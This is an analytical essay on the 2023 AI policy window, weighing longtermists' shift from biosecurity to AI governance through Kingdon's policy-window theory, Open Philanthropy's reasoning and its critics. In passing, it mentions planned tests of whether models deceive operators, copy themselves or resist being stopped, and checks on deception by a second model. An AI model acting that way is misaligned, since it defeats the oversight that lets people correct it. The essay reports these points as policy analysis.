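# The 2023 AI policy window and the longtermist choice between AI governance and biosecurity

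## What happened in 2023 and the terms of the dispute

In the autumn of 2023 the US government moved forward on artificial intelligence (AI) and backward on biological threats, which some philosophers and donors rank among the gravest dangers facing humanity. On 30 September the authorisation of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), the main US law on preparing for disease outbreaks and biological attacks, lapsed because Congress had not renewed it. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. On 1 and 2 November the British government gathered ministers, company heads and researchers at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Member states of the World Health Organization were still negotiating a pandemic treaty that they had agreed in 2021 to draft.

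The contrast mattered to longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future and so to preventing human extinction or permanent collapse. They had worked on both AI and engineered pandemics for years, then put a growing share of their effort into AI. Their largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), cited the change in policy as one reason. Whether that was a good reason depends on how a burst of government interest changes the value of an extra dollar or year of work.

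### The sequence of events

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) reports that it gained 100 million users in under two months and alerted policymakers to the harm such systems might do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers and company heads signed the letter, and much press coverage then turned to long-term dangers and the fear of extinction. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with several hundred researchers and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI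 Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British summit in June, and in July the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. PAHPA lapsed on 30 September, and Biden signed his order a month later. At the November summit 28 governments, including those of the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. In early December European Union negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the EU's AI Act.

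The signatories of the May statement said governments should take AI as seriously as pandemics. Four months later Congress let the pandemic law lapse. This left biosecurity without the renewed mandate that its advocates had expected, though it did not close every programme under the act, since Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires.

### Why longtermists compare AI with pandemics

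Longtermism developed among philosophers at Oxford and in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or a career. Longtermists argue that if humanity survives, far more people may live in the future than are alive today. An event that killed everyone, or left civilisation unable to recover, would mean the loss of those future lives as well as present ones, so even a small cut in the chance of such an event can outweigh large benefits to people now. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate such small changes, or deny that the living owe anything to people who may never exist, but most people in the dispute over 2023 accept the longtermist premise.

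Longtermists rank engineered pandemics and AI near the top of their priorities for similar reasons. Asteroids and volcanoes have threatened humans for hundreds of thousands of years without ending the species, which suggests that the risk in any one century is low. There is no such record for technologies that are a few decades old. An engineered pathogen, released accidentally or deliberately, could spread more easily than a natural one and kill more of the people it infected. Advanced AI might escape human control, or give enormous power to whoever directed it. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI that humans fail to control and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. He added that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, which would be enough to close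 the gap between them.

The two causes also draw on the same money and people. The same foundations fund both, and a graduate who wants to reduce extinction risk by working in government can usually take only one job at a time. But some work serves both causes. Anderljung and Korinek list help with acquiring biological weapons among the possible dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), so a safeguard on such a model can also protect against a pandemic.

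### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

To choose between causes, longtermists and their funders commonly compare three factors. Importance is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is a matter of how few resources the problem already receives, which determines how large a proportional increase one more dollar makes. Written as fractions, the three multiply to give the quantity that a donor wants to know, because the intermediate terms cancel:

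good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

For the last fraction, one dollar adds a millionth to a field that spends $1 million a year and a billionth to a field that spends $1 billion. Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the result, and a factor near zero keeps the result small even if the other two are large. For example, spending money on even the worst danger does little good if nothing the money can buy would reduce it.

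A summit or an executive order does not change how bad extinction would be, so the events of 2023 mainly affect tractability and neglectedness, possibly in opposite directions. When officials want to act, a research paper or an adviser is more likely to shape a rule, which makes the work more tractable. But official interest also attracts other funders, companies and civil servants, so the work becomes less neglected. An extra dollar could therefore do more good than before, or less.

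Tractability in this sense also measures progress on the problem, so a donor who helps pass a new law has made progress only if the law lowers the risk.

### How policy windows open and close

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the idea of a policy window in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. Kingdon wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. He studied US federal policy on health and transport and, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his theory, the multiple streams framework, as an explanation of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can see the same issue in more than one way.

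Kingdon described three largely separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should act on, often because a statistic worsens or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups draft and revise proposals, mostly out of public view, and discard those that look unworkable or unacceptable to politicians. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, pressure from organised interests and what politicians take to be the national mood. A window opens when a change, usually in the problem or politics stream, gives advocates a chance to join all three. If they succeed, the subject is much more likely to come up for a decision by legislators or a president. Kingdon did not claim that an open window guarantees a law, or that any resulting law would be good.

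Someone has to connect solutions to problems, and Kingdon called the people who try policy entrepreneurs. The definition quoted in Mintrom (2019) distinguishes them by their willingness to invest "time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" in the hope of a later return. They typically have a solution first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that this order makes sense because policymakers' attention often moves to another subject before anyone can work through the options from scratch, so a proposal may have to exist before the attention arrives. They add that most windows close before anyone exploits them.

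*Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, the Commons Library's summary of Kingdon for campaigners, lists several reasons why policy windows close, including a belief that the problem has been dealt with, a sense that the effort is going nowhere, the end of the crisis, the departure of a key official, and a failure to settle on a single proposal. Even a modest measure can therefore close a window if the officials who adopted it feel they have done their part, and advocates who miss the window have to wait for another.

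Some policy windows open on a schedule. Kingdon's standard example was a programme due for renewal, and by that test biosecurity had a window in September 2023, a date everyone in the field had known for years. The AI window opened without warning after a product launch. Longtermists therefore had two windows in 2023, but only the one for AI led to a decision that year.

### Attention and the prospect of action

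Salience is the amount of attention that the public, the press and politicians give an issue, whether or not anyone can move them to act well on it. Bruinsma and colleagues build on the agenda-setting research of Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who found that news media strongly influence which subjects people think about but have less influence on the views they form. A later Swedish study by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck found that issues with more coverage in the traditional news came to seem more important to the public over time, while issues low on the media agenda showed no such effect. More coverage can therefore make an issue seem more important even when the underlying danger has not changed, and these findings give no reason to think that donors or researchers are exempt.

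An issue can be highly salient but not very tractable. The US Electoral College is back in the news at every presidential election, and most Americans tell pollsters they would rather elect the president by popular vote. But abolishing it would take a constitutional amendment, which needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and many of the states reformers need to win over believe they benefit from the current system. Another $10 million for the campaign would bring more coverage but hardly improve its chances. Obscure issues can be more tractable. When an agency revises a technical standard that few voters have heard of, a handful of well-prepared comments can change the text.

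Public debate about AI did not closely match political action either. Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI between January 2000 and 25 October 2023. They found 318 and judged that only 74 were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of these and politicians 14, and the researchers describe the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI while the European Union legislated. They also saw a trend towards short-term risks from 2022 onwards, so more talk of AI risk did not necessarily mean more talk of extinction. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it is a reason to check what people were attending to in 2023 before treating the amount of attention as an opportunity for longtermists in particular.

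Salience and tractability affect each other. Public worry is part of Kingdon's politics stream, and politicians who ignored an adviser when an issue drew little attention may listen when it draws more. Attention also rouses opponents who might have left a less prominent issue alone.

### What longtermists believed before the window

Before ChatGPT, longtermists who considered AI highly important often doubted that policy work could do much about it yet. Luke Muehlhauser explained the doubt in a post on Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, written around the end of 2020. The grants aimed to reduce catastrophic risk from "transformative AI", software that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. It was hard to tell which intermediate goals would reduce that risk. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might make catastrophe less likely, or it might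 favour AI development in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster progress in AI might help through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to develop safeguards.

Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that the funder does not know whether reaching the goal would do good or harm. It can remove most of a grant's value. If a rule has a 60 percent chance of doing a certain amount of good and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is only a fifth of the hoped-for benefit. Muehlhauser wrote that such discounts were often large enough for Open Philanthropy not to prioritise a goal. A policy window raises the chance that a rule will pass without reducing this uncertainty, so it multiplies a small expected benefit if the funder is right about the sign and an expected harm if the funder is wrong. For 2023 to have changed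 the case for AI governance as much as its advocates believed, longtermists needed some confidence about which rules would help, as well as governments willing to adopt them.

His model of success was the effort to control the Soviet nuclear arsenal, which held more than 27,000 weapons when the country began to break up in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on proliferation, which produced a report by Ash Carter and others on controlling the arsenal. Shortly before publication, Carter and his co-authors presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced a bill they had drafted with Carter's help. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The episode closely fits Kingdon's account, since a problem arose suddenly, specialists had a proposal and senators were ready to promote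 it. But it is a success picked out in hindsight, and there is no similar story about the foundations that prepared for policy windows that never opened.

Muehlhauser thought that relatively few people in AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI. He found this understandable because the issues were speculative, lay beyond most planning horizons and might be intractable until later. A funder who believed they might become tractable only later had reason to watch for a time when governments became interested.

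Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) worried more about the risks of waiting. In *Bridging the Gap*, they argued in January 2021 that AI policy was a young field in which people could still choose how to frame problems and which instruments to use. They called this a "closing window of opportunity", but meant a slower closing than Kingdon's, as public perceptions and commercial interests gradually became fixed. They also thought that political moods could shift within years and make progress much harder, while early gains might last. They expected current policy research to stay useful for longer than sceptics assumed, and doubted that many people deeply held the view that scholars should wait because future AI systems or the laws around them would be too different for present work to be of use.

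Their remedy was for specialists in AI's present harms and specialists in its long-term dangers to cooperate on measures that both could support for different reasons. They warned that a community could lose its standing with policymakers if its rival projects fought over policymakers' attention as though the amount were fixed. They were writing about factions within AI policy, but the question of whether attention to one danger comes at the expense of another also arises between AI and biosecurity.

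Some longtermists who already worked with governments had less patience with colleagues who said that nobody yet knew which policies to support. They thought these colleagues were overlooking the guidance that officials were then drafting. In their view, some of the policies were clearly worth supporting, such as advice that companies test dangerous self-improving systems in isolation.

Defenders of the later move towards AI argue that governments had become willing to act on a grave risk, so an extra dollar or adviser could reduce that risk more than before, and more than the same resources could achieve in biosecurity. Critics argue that longtermists mistook attention to AI for tractability and joined a field that was growing anyway, drawing resources away from pandemic work that fewer people were willing to fund.

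## The case that longtermists followed real opportunities

Alexander Berger (2024), the head of Open Philanthropy, explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, published that March, why AI's new prominence had affected its plans. He was reporting on an internal review, begun at the end of 2022, of how to divide money between a portfolio for global health and wellbeing and one for global catastrophic risks, which covers both AI and biosecurity. The review favoured catastrophic risks, partly for financial reasons unconnected with AI policy. Berger called the increased salience of AI "a more complicated consideration" and discussed it in terms of neglectedness, tractability and importance.

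### Berger's reasoning on the three factors

Berger accepted that AI risk had become less neglected in the sense that mainstream news now covered it often. But he still saw little philanthropic money going to it from anyone else, which made Open Philanthropy "as eager as ever to be involved". Where Open Philanthropy lacks clear data on returns, it assumes that cutting the money available to a field by 1 percent makes the next dollar about 1 percent more effective. On that assumption, news coverage makes a grant less valuable only if it brings in other funders.

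This reasoning left out public money. The AI Safety Institutes that Berger cited as a sign of progress hired researchers and spent government funds, which also made the field less neglected. His defenders can reply that grants pay for work that governments will not fund. An institute can test a company's model, for example, but it is unlikely to campaign for a law that its own ministers oppose.

Berger was less guarded about tractability. He wrote that to see the "sea change" one need only look at the "raft of legislation", the high-level international meetings and the new institutes in the US, the UK and Japan. He added that the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable policies, had widened significantly. That could help a funder even before any law passed, because officials could now consider proposals they would once have dismissed. But all of Berger's evidence concerned what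 governments were willing to do, and he did not estimate how much the new measures would reduce the risk.

Berger had also come to think AI more important. Some of his colleagues had already thought breakthroughs like those of the previous two years were highly likely, so the new models surprised them less. Berger himself thought the continued rapid advances made transformative outcomes more likely and raised the value of avoiding bad ones. This gave him a reason to put more money into AI than he had a few years earlier, even if governments lost interest in it.

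Berger was comparing catastrophic risks with global health, and he did not say that a dollar would do more good in AI than in biosecurity. The review does not discuss, as it does for AI, whether pandemic policy had become more or less tractable. A longtermist could use Berger's reasons for thinking AI work had improved to argue for moving from biosecurity to AI, but would still have to compare the two fields.

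### From open questions to twelve proposals

Willing governments are little help to a funder who doesn't know which policies to ask for. In mid-2021, Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, still didn't know. He wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible policy goals with experienced people in the field and had found "very little consensus" on which would do more good than harm. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought strategic agreement had been easier to reach in biosecurity, which was then a reason to expect more from policy work there.

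The uncertainty lasted until shortly before the window opened. In October and November 2022, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people with knowledge of the field how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals, and 107 responded. The researchers ran the survey because they still saw limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck.

In April 2023 Muehlhauser published a list of 12 US policies that he tentatively thought would reduce existential risk from AI. He wrote that "much has changed" since he had described how hard it was to choose such goals.

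Three of the ideas concern hardware. Developers need large clusters of advanced chips to train the most capable models at a reasonable cost, and chips are easier to count than software. Muehlhauser proposed that the government track the most advanced chips and require a licence from anyone who assembles large numbers of them. Otherwise a developer could escape the other rules by training a model on computers officials didn't know about. He also wanted security features on the chips themselves, which could help officials check that companies were obeying the rules or limit what a chip could do. His third idea was a way to shut down large clusters quickly, such as a power switch with no network connection. As far as he knew, most data centres did not have one.

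Another six ideas were aimed at the companies that develop frontier AI:

- a licence to develop such models
- export controls on the models
- strict information security, so that others could not steal them
- safety tests, including some by an independent auditor
- compulsory reporting of certain incidents
- clearer legal liability for harm.

The licence would make the security rules easier to enforce, because officials would know who was building what. Muehlhauser pointed to aviation as an example for incident reporting. Companies would report certain accidents and close calls to a regulator, in many cases confidentially, and the regulator could use the reports to learn where the dangers lay and adapt its precautions. The remaining ideas were public funding for AI safety research and for defensive information security, and a narrow antitrust exception that would let rival companies cooperate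 on safety.

Muehlhauser cautioned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do net harm, and that, to his knowledge, none was detailed enough for a government to adopt immediately. Experts had begun drafting the details of most of them. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream contained proposals when attention arrived, but much of the work on them was unfinished.

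Licensing proposals then advanced quickly. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal on 19 April and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. By October, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had included licensing in a bipartisan framework for AI legislation. Politico did not show that Alstott's proposal led them to do so, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had also urged Congress to adopt licensing.

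People still disagreed about whether licensing would have helped. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the firms that already led the market. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules aimed only at frontier models would burden the richest developers and spare smaller ones whose systems were less dangerous. His answer works as long as the rules cover only companies that can afford them, but Raji's objection would apply if a start-up needed a licence to compete at the frontier.

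### The argument from readiness

Longtermists had prepared for a time when politicians would ask for help. In 2021, nobody agreed on the right policies, so Muehlhauser advised people to build skills and credibility that would be useful whichever policies came to look best. He suggested aiming for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the decisions that mattered most. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Technology and national security officials in the US, China and a few other places would make many of the decisions.

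Open Philanthropy had funded AI work since 2015, and some of the money paid to place people near government officials. According to Politico, it effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government and think tanks. By October 2023, more than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and research institutes. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their belief in long-term AI risk. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) nevertheless described Open Philanthropy's influence as covert.

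Berger saw these years of preparation as a success. He wrote that many grantees were "well-prepared" when AI became a subject of policy debate, and that without Open Philanthropy's efforts "policymakers would have been slower to act". He was judging his own organisation's work, and the claim about policymakers can't be tested. But it is easy to believe that the grantees were well-prepared, since people on both sides of the argument over the fellows told Politico that Washington had too few staff with technical expertise.

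The economic argument is that such preparation is more useful at some times than at others. A fellow who understands how companies test their models is somewhat useful to a senator in any year, but much more so in the months when the senator's office is drafting a bill. Earlier spending on training had put people in place whom a further grant could support immediately, though that spending was not in itself a reason to spend more. If those people had turned to other subjects in 2023, their funders would have paid for eight years of preparation and then missed the period when it was most useful.

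Even Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and one of the funder's sharpest critics, told Politico that Congress had a very limited attention span for technology. "There's a sense that we get one shot", he said. He wanted Congress to deal with the harms of existing AI and feared that longtermists would use up its attention on speculative dangers. Longtermists who considered those dangers real could see the same short attention span as a reason to act before others used it up.

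Berger also expressed regret that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. He wrote that it lacked the staff to pursue all the opportunities created by the new attention to AI. If he was right, good projects were still unassessed, and an extra grantmaker in 2023 would have been especially valuable. He drew a similar lesson from lead poisoning, a promising cause that Open Philanthropy had spent years researching before committing to it.

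This is a better argument for keeping experienced people in AI policy than for sending new ones there. A graduate who began to retrain in 2024 might need several years to become useful to a minister or a senator. They would arrive in time if the important decisions take as long as Muehlhauser guessed, but too late if Congress was about to move on to another subject, as Venkatasubramanian feared.

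### Whether advocates caused the measures of 2023

Two days after Biden signed his order, Matthew Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argued that substantial regulation of AI would probably have come anyway. He thought that governments generally regulate frightening new technologies, and that the timing of the year's events suggested they were prompted more by impressive language models than by any special push from effective altruists. He did not conclude that people should leave the field, but he wanted them to focus on making the rules thoughtful and well aimed, and to spend less effort on public campaigns for regulation as such.

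Some of his readers objected that the measures did not "just happen". One credited much of the progress to people already worried about AI safety and took it as a sign that they should redouble their efforts. Another, Siebe Rozendal, argued that effective altruists had spent years making the idea of extinction from AI respectable, and that this had made it easier for eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to read the arguments and speak openly about their concerns.

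China and the European Union moved to regulate AI without needing longtermists to persuade them, which supports Barnett's view that regulation would have come anyway. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, both before ChatGPT was released. Fear of extinction had less influence in China, where 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to check training data and test what their models produced, but the accompanying standard did not focus on catastrophic risks.

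The content of the rules, however, overlapped with longtermist concerns. Executive Order 14110 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, safety test results and protections against theft. These requirements resemble several items on Muehlhauser's list, although reporting to the government is a much lighter duty than obtaining a licence. A year earlier, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had concentrated on issues such as discrimination and privacy. In Britain, the new AI Safety Institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or adapt to attempts to stop them. Officials concerned only with problems such as biased hiring software would have had little reason to plan these tests.

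There is also some direct evidence of influence on the US order, much of it from an opponent. In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz told RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that RAND appeared to have had an "outsized role" in drafting the order. Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts and been particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting requirements. He added that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had given Congress in September 2023. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND assisted the White House, while a spokesman described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

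Cruz wanted to discredit the order, so he had reason to exaggerate how much of it outsiders had written. The six matching recommendations are weak evidence by themselves, because the official testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, and the White House may already have settled on the same measures by then. The written drafts are stronger evidence, if Politico described them correctly. RAND describes its role modestly, but even it acknowledges that its staff helped shape some of the text.

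Shared personnel do not prove that a funder controlled the result. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Ben Buchanan joined the Biden White House from a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and later helped design restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. The newspaper notes that donors often choose people who already agree with them, and Buchanan said he answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The first of the major chip controls dates from October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, so at least one person with this background was able to influence AI policy without waiting for public interest.

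Officials had their own reasons to listen to longtermists. Tantum Collins, who had worked on AI in the White House, said in October 2023 that some of the dangers longtermists emphasised, such as AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, fitted existing national security priorities well (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*). Institutions in the US government had long worried about both, though not mainly in connection with AI. Advocates therefore had an easier task than persuading officials to fear extinction, but the government might have acted on these dangers without the advocates' help.

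The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT got governments interested in AI, and that people whom longtermists had funded then influenced some of what those governments wrote. This supports the claim that preparation helped. It does not show that another adviser or another million dollars would have had a similar effect in 2024, when many more people were trying to influence the same officials.

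### What has to be true for the case to hold

Longtermists were right to follow the opening only if governments were going to do more than talk. One of Barnett's readers, Harrison Durland, suggested checking how often similar political speeches and gestures had led to real action in the past. He worried that officials would delay the response, weaken it or direct it at lesser dangers before moving on to the next crisis. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies completed more than a hundred actions on schedule in the first year of the US order. But those actions may still have had little to do with extinction, as Durland feared.

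Longtermists' added effort also had to change what governments did. The RAND drafts suggest it sometimes could, at least when it came from experienced people whom officials already trusted. A new campaign group without such contacts could not expect the same results, so the value of pursuing the opportunity depended heavily on who pursued it.

Finally, the gains had to last long enough to affect the AI systems that longtermists feared, which did not yet exist. Cruz's letter quotes RAND researchers who warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider more permanent laws. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Defenders of the 2023 effort can still argue that officials learned how to test AI models and that companies grew used to sharing safety information with governments, neither of which a president can undo by revoking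 an order. But both could fade if the officials leave and nothing obliges the companies to continue.

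## The case that longtermists followed public attention

Critics of the turn towards AI make several distinct objections. Some think governments would have acted without longtermist help, and others think longtermists pushed for binding laws too early. Still others object to the influence of money and prestige, or believe that the next capable person could do more good working on pandemics. People often treat these objections as one, but they rest on different facts, so a longtermist could accept one and reject the rest.

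### Rules that might have come anyway

In his post of 1 November 2023, which attributed the year's events to impressive language models, Barnett also wrote that many stories of AI catastrophe relied on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which nobody outside a small group of insiders does much about the danger until it is too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk of extinction from AI, had argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning no event that would make it common knowledge that the time had come to act. Barnett replied that governments had begun to respond while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. He expected the rules to become stricter and broader as the systems grew more powerful.

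He was confident of this because people often plan ahead and take advice from experts, because AI would improve noticeably over several years, giving researchers time to demonstrate how it could fail, and because people naturally care about not being killed. He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the US would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Examples include testing a model in a simulation or having a second model check its answers for lies.

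If Barnett was right, a government's willingness to act could make an extra advocate less useful. Suppose a campaign raises a safety law's chance of passing from 30 percent to 50 percent, a gain of 20 percentage points. If public alarm then raises the chance without a campaign to 85 percent, the same campaign might add only 5 points. A funder who looked only at how many laws were passing might credit the campaign with most of the progress. Berger's evidence for greater tractability, the new legislation and institutes, is consistent with the campaign adding either 20 points or 5.

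Barnett cared more about the quality of the rules than about campaigns for them, and he cited the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to explain why. Congress passed the act in 1998 with strong support from both parties. It banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted material, even by people who were not infringing copyright, and some critics believe it discouraged cryptography research around the world. Barnett feared that legislators would make similar mistakes with AI if they rushed.

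He also wanted longtermists to look for dangers that governments would probably miss, such as "value drift", the possibility that the values of future AI systems would gradually move away from human ones. If such problems turned out to be easy or hopeless, he thought it might be worth working on better institutions or on preventing suffering on a vast scale. He never mentions biosecurity in the post. His argument supports moving people into biosecurity only if governments wouldn't deal with engineered pandemics unprompted. The lapse of PAHPA a month earlier is some evidence that they wouldn't.

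Ulrik Horn was one of the readers of Barnett's post who thought longtermists might deserve some of the credit. He added that politicians might pay less attention or make worse decisions if the organisations behind the work lost money or staff. As evidence, he cited a ranking that placed two institutes concerned with extinction risk above Chatham House, a much older think tank, on AI. Horn had not examined the method closely, and a ranking is a poor measure of influence on laws. But he had found a difficulty in Barnett's advice, because a forecast that America will regulate AI by 2035 assumes that longtermists are still lobbying for regulation and so doesn't show what would happen if they left.

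The disagreement also depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Greg Colbourn, another reader, worried that governments at the Bletchley summit had not even considered a moratorium. If only a halt would prevent disaster, the ordinary regulation that governments adopt by default would leave most of the danger in place. Barnett saw no strong evidence that a halt was necessary. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he described himself as more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation. Someone who thinks the danger is greater can still use his test of what an advocate adds, but may find many more problems that governments will not solve on their own.

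### Binding rules before visible harm

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, accepted that a real window had opened after the release of ChatGPT but thought advocates had used it badly. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, written a month after Trump's election, Leicht (2024) argued that the window was too small for their ambitions. He doubted that all the reports and meetings had made a comprehensive safety law much more likely to pass by, say, 2028.

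Leicht thought the main problem was that the window opened before AI systems had most of the abilities that worried longtermists. Advocates therefore had to ask for restrictions on technology that did not yet exist, and to justify them by describing disasters vividly. Their organisations usually added that any particular disaster might never happen, but people who heard the warnings in short meetings or read them in the press remembered only the disaster. When it did not happen, officials had a reason to discount the next warning. Leicht believed this had already happened with some claims about AI and biological weapons.

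Companies also have to file reports and hire compliance staff as soon as such rules take effect, while the benefit is preventing a catastrophe years later. Voters notice no improvement in their lives in the meantime, so the rules are easy to argue against, especially when politicians in Europe and America are already complaining about bureaucracy.

California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, failed in 2024 and, according to Leicht, left behind an organised opposition. The bill's critics included academics who favoured open-source software and companies that were not market leaders, and most still opposed it after its sponsors made substantial concessions. Leicht wrote that these critics would already know one another and which attacks worked next time.

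The advocates' allies also caused them trouble. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the California bill, which let opponents portray the campaign as an attempt to protect jobs by slowing AI down. In Brussels, safety advocates who wanted rules for general-purpose models ended up defending the whole AI Act alongside a broad coalition whose other demands were unpopular with industry and the right. But when safety advocates backed testing requirements that the leading AI companies could accept, civil society groups accused them of helping those companies capture their regulator. Raji made this kind of objection to licensing.

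Leicht thought the window would have been better used to strengthen institutions. He regarded the AI Safety Institutes as the main success of the period because they had built up expertise and credibility without provoking much resistance. Officials could have given them more money and a firmer legal basis, so that governments would have trusted advisers when the dangers became more concrete. Where an institute did run into political trouble, as in the US, he blamed its connection with more contentious policy.

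He describes a choice between trying now and saving strength for a later attempt. Which is better depends on how likely another window is, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a push now has a 10 percent chance of producing an effective and lasting law. Suppose also that the next window would offer a 50 percent chance if advocates had waited, but only 35 percent if they had already tried and failed, because opponents would be better organised. If another window is certain to open before the danger arrives, waiting gives a 50 percent chance of success, while pushing now gives about 42 percent (10 percent plus 35 percent of the remaining 90). If the chance of another window in time is only 20 percent, waiting gives 10 percent and pushing now gives about 16. With these figures, waiting is better only if the chance of a second window is above roughly 54 percent.

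Leicht made an exception for people who believed 2023 was the only chance. He thought they had not moved too early and should arguably have pushed harder, since the measures they obtained were neither binding nor durable enough. He also admitted that his case was less persuasive to anyone who expected sudden jumps in AI's abilities, with no smaller accident beforehand to alert the public. Barnett also assumed gradual progress when he predicted that governments would adapt, so a longtermist who rejects that assumption has reason to resist both arguments.

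It is also hard to know how much of the opposition the advocates could have avoided. Companies would probably have fought the first serious attempt to impose binding rules on them whenever it came, and they might have had more money at stake in a later window. Ministers funded the institutes because of the same alarm that drew opponents to the legislation, so the institutes can't be neatly separated from the campaign. Leicht's argument is strongest against using up scarce credibility on bills that were unlikely to pass. It gives no reason to have ignored the window, and he did not propose moving anyone to biosecurity.

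### Whether longtermists created the demand they followed

Outside critics told Politico in October 2023 that longtermist money had distorted the debate in Washington. They said repetition and funded fellowships had made extinction risk seem more established there than it was. Lazzaro, writing about the Politico report in *Fortune*, emphasised that the funder also had ties to leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

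The Horizon Institute received large sums for a young organisation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Open Philanthropy gave it its first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

Funding of this kind can mislead the funder as well as the officials. A senator might hear about extinction risk from a fellow in her own office, a think-tank report and an expert witness, and take them for three independent opinions when one foundation supported all three. If she then calls for action, the foundation may count her interest as evidence that the issue has become more tractable and spend more on it. Some of the political demand that Berger saw in 2023 could have come from his own organisation's grants.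 Such demand would still be useful, since a senator can help pass a good law whoever persuaded her. But demand that depends on continued funding is more fragile, and it is weaker evidence that the argument would convince someone who had heard it only once.

A programme can shape debate by deciding which subjects deserve experts, so Horizon's denial that it promoted particular policies and the funder's defence of licensing do not rule out indirect influence. Other facts are stronger evidence against the critics. ChatGPT gave politicians a reason to worry about AI that no foundation had paid for, and eminent scientists who did not need a fellowship endorsed the warnings.

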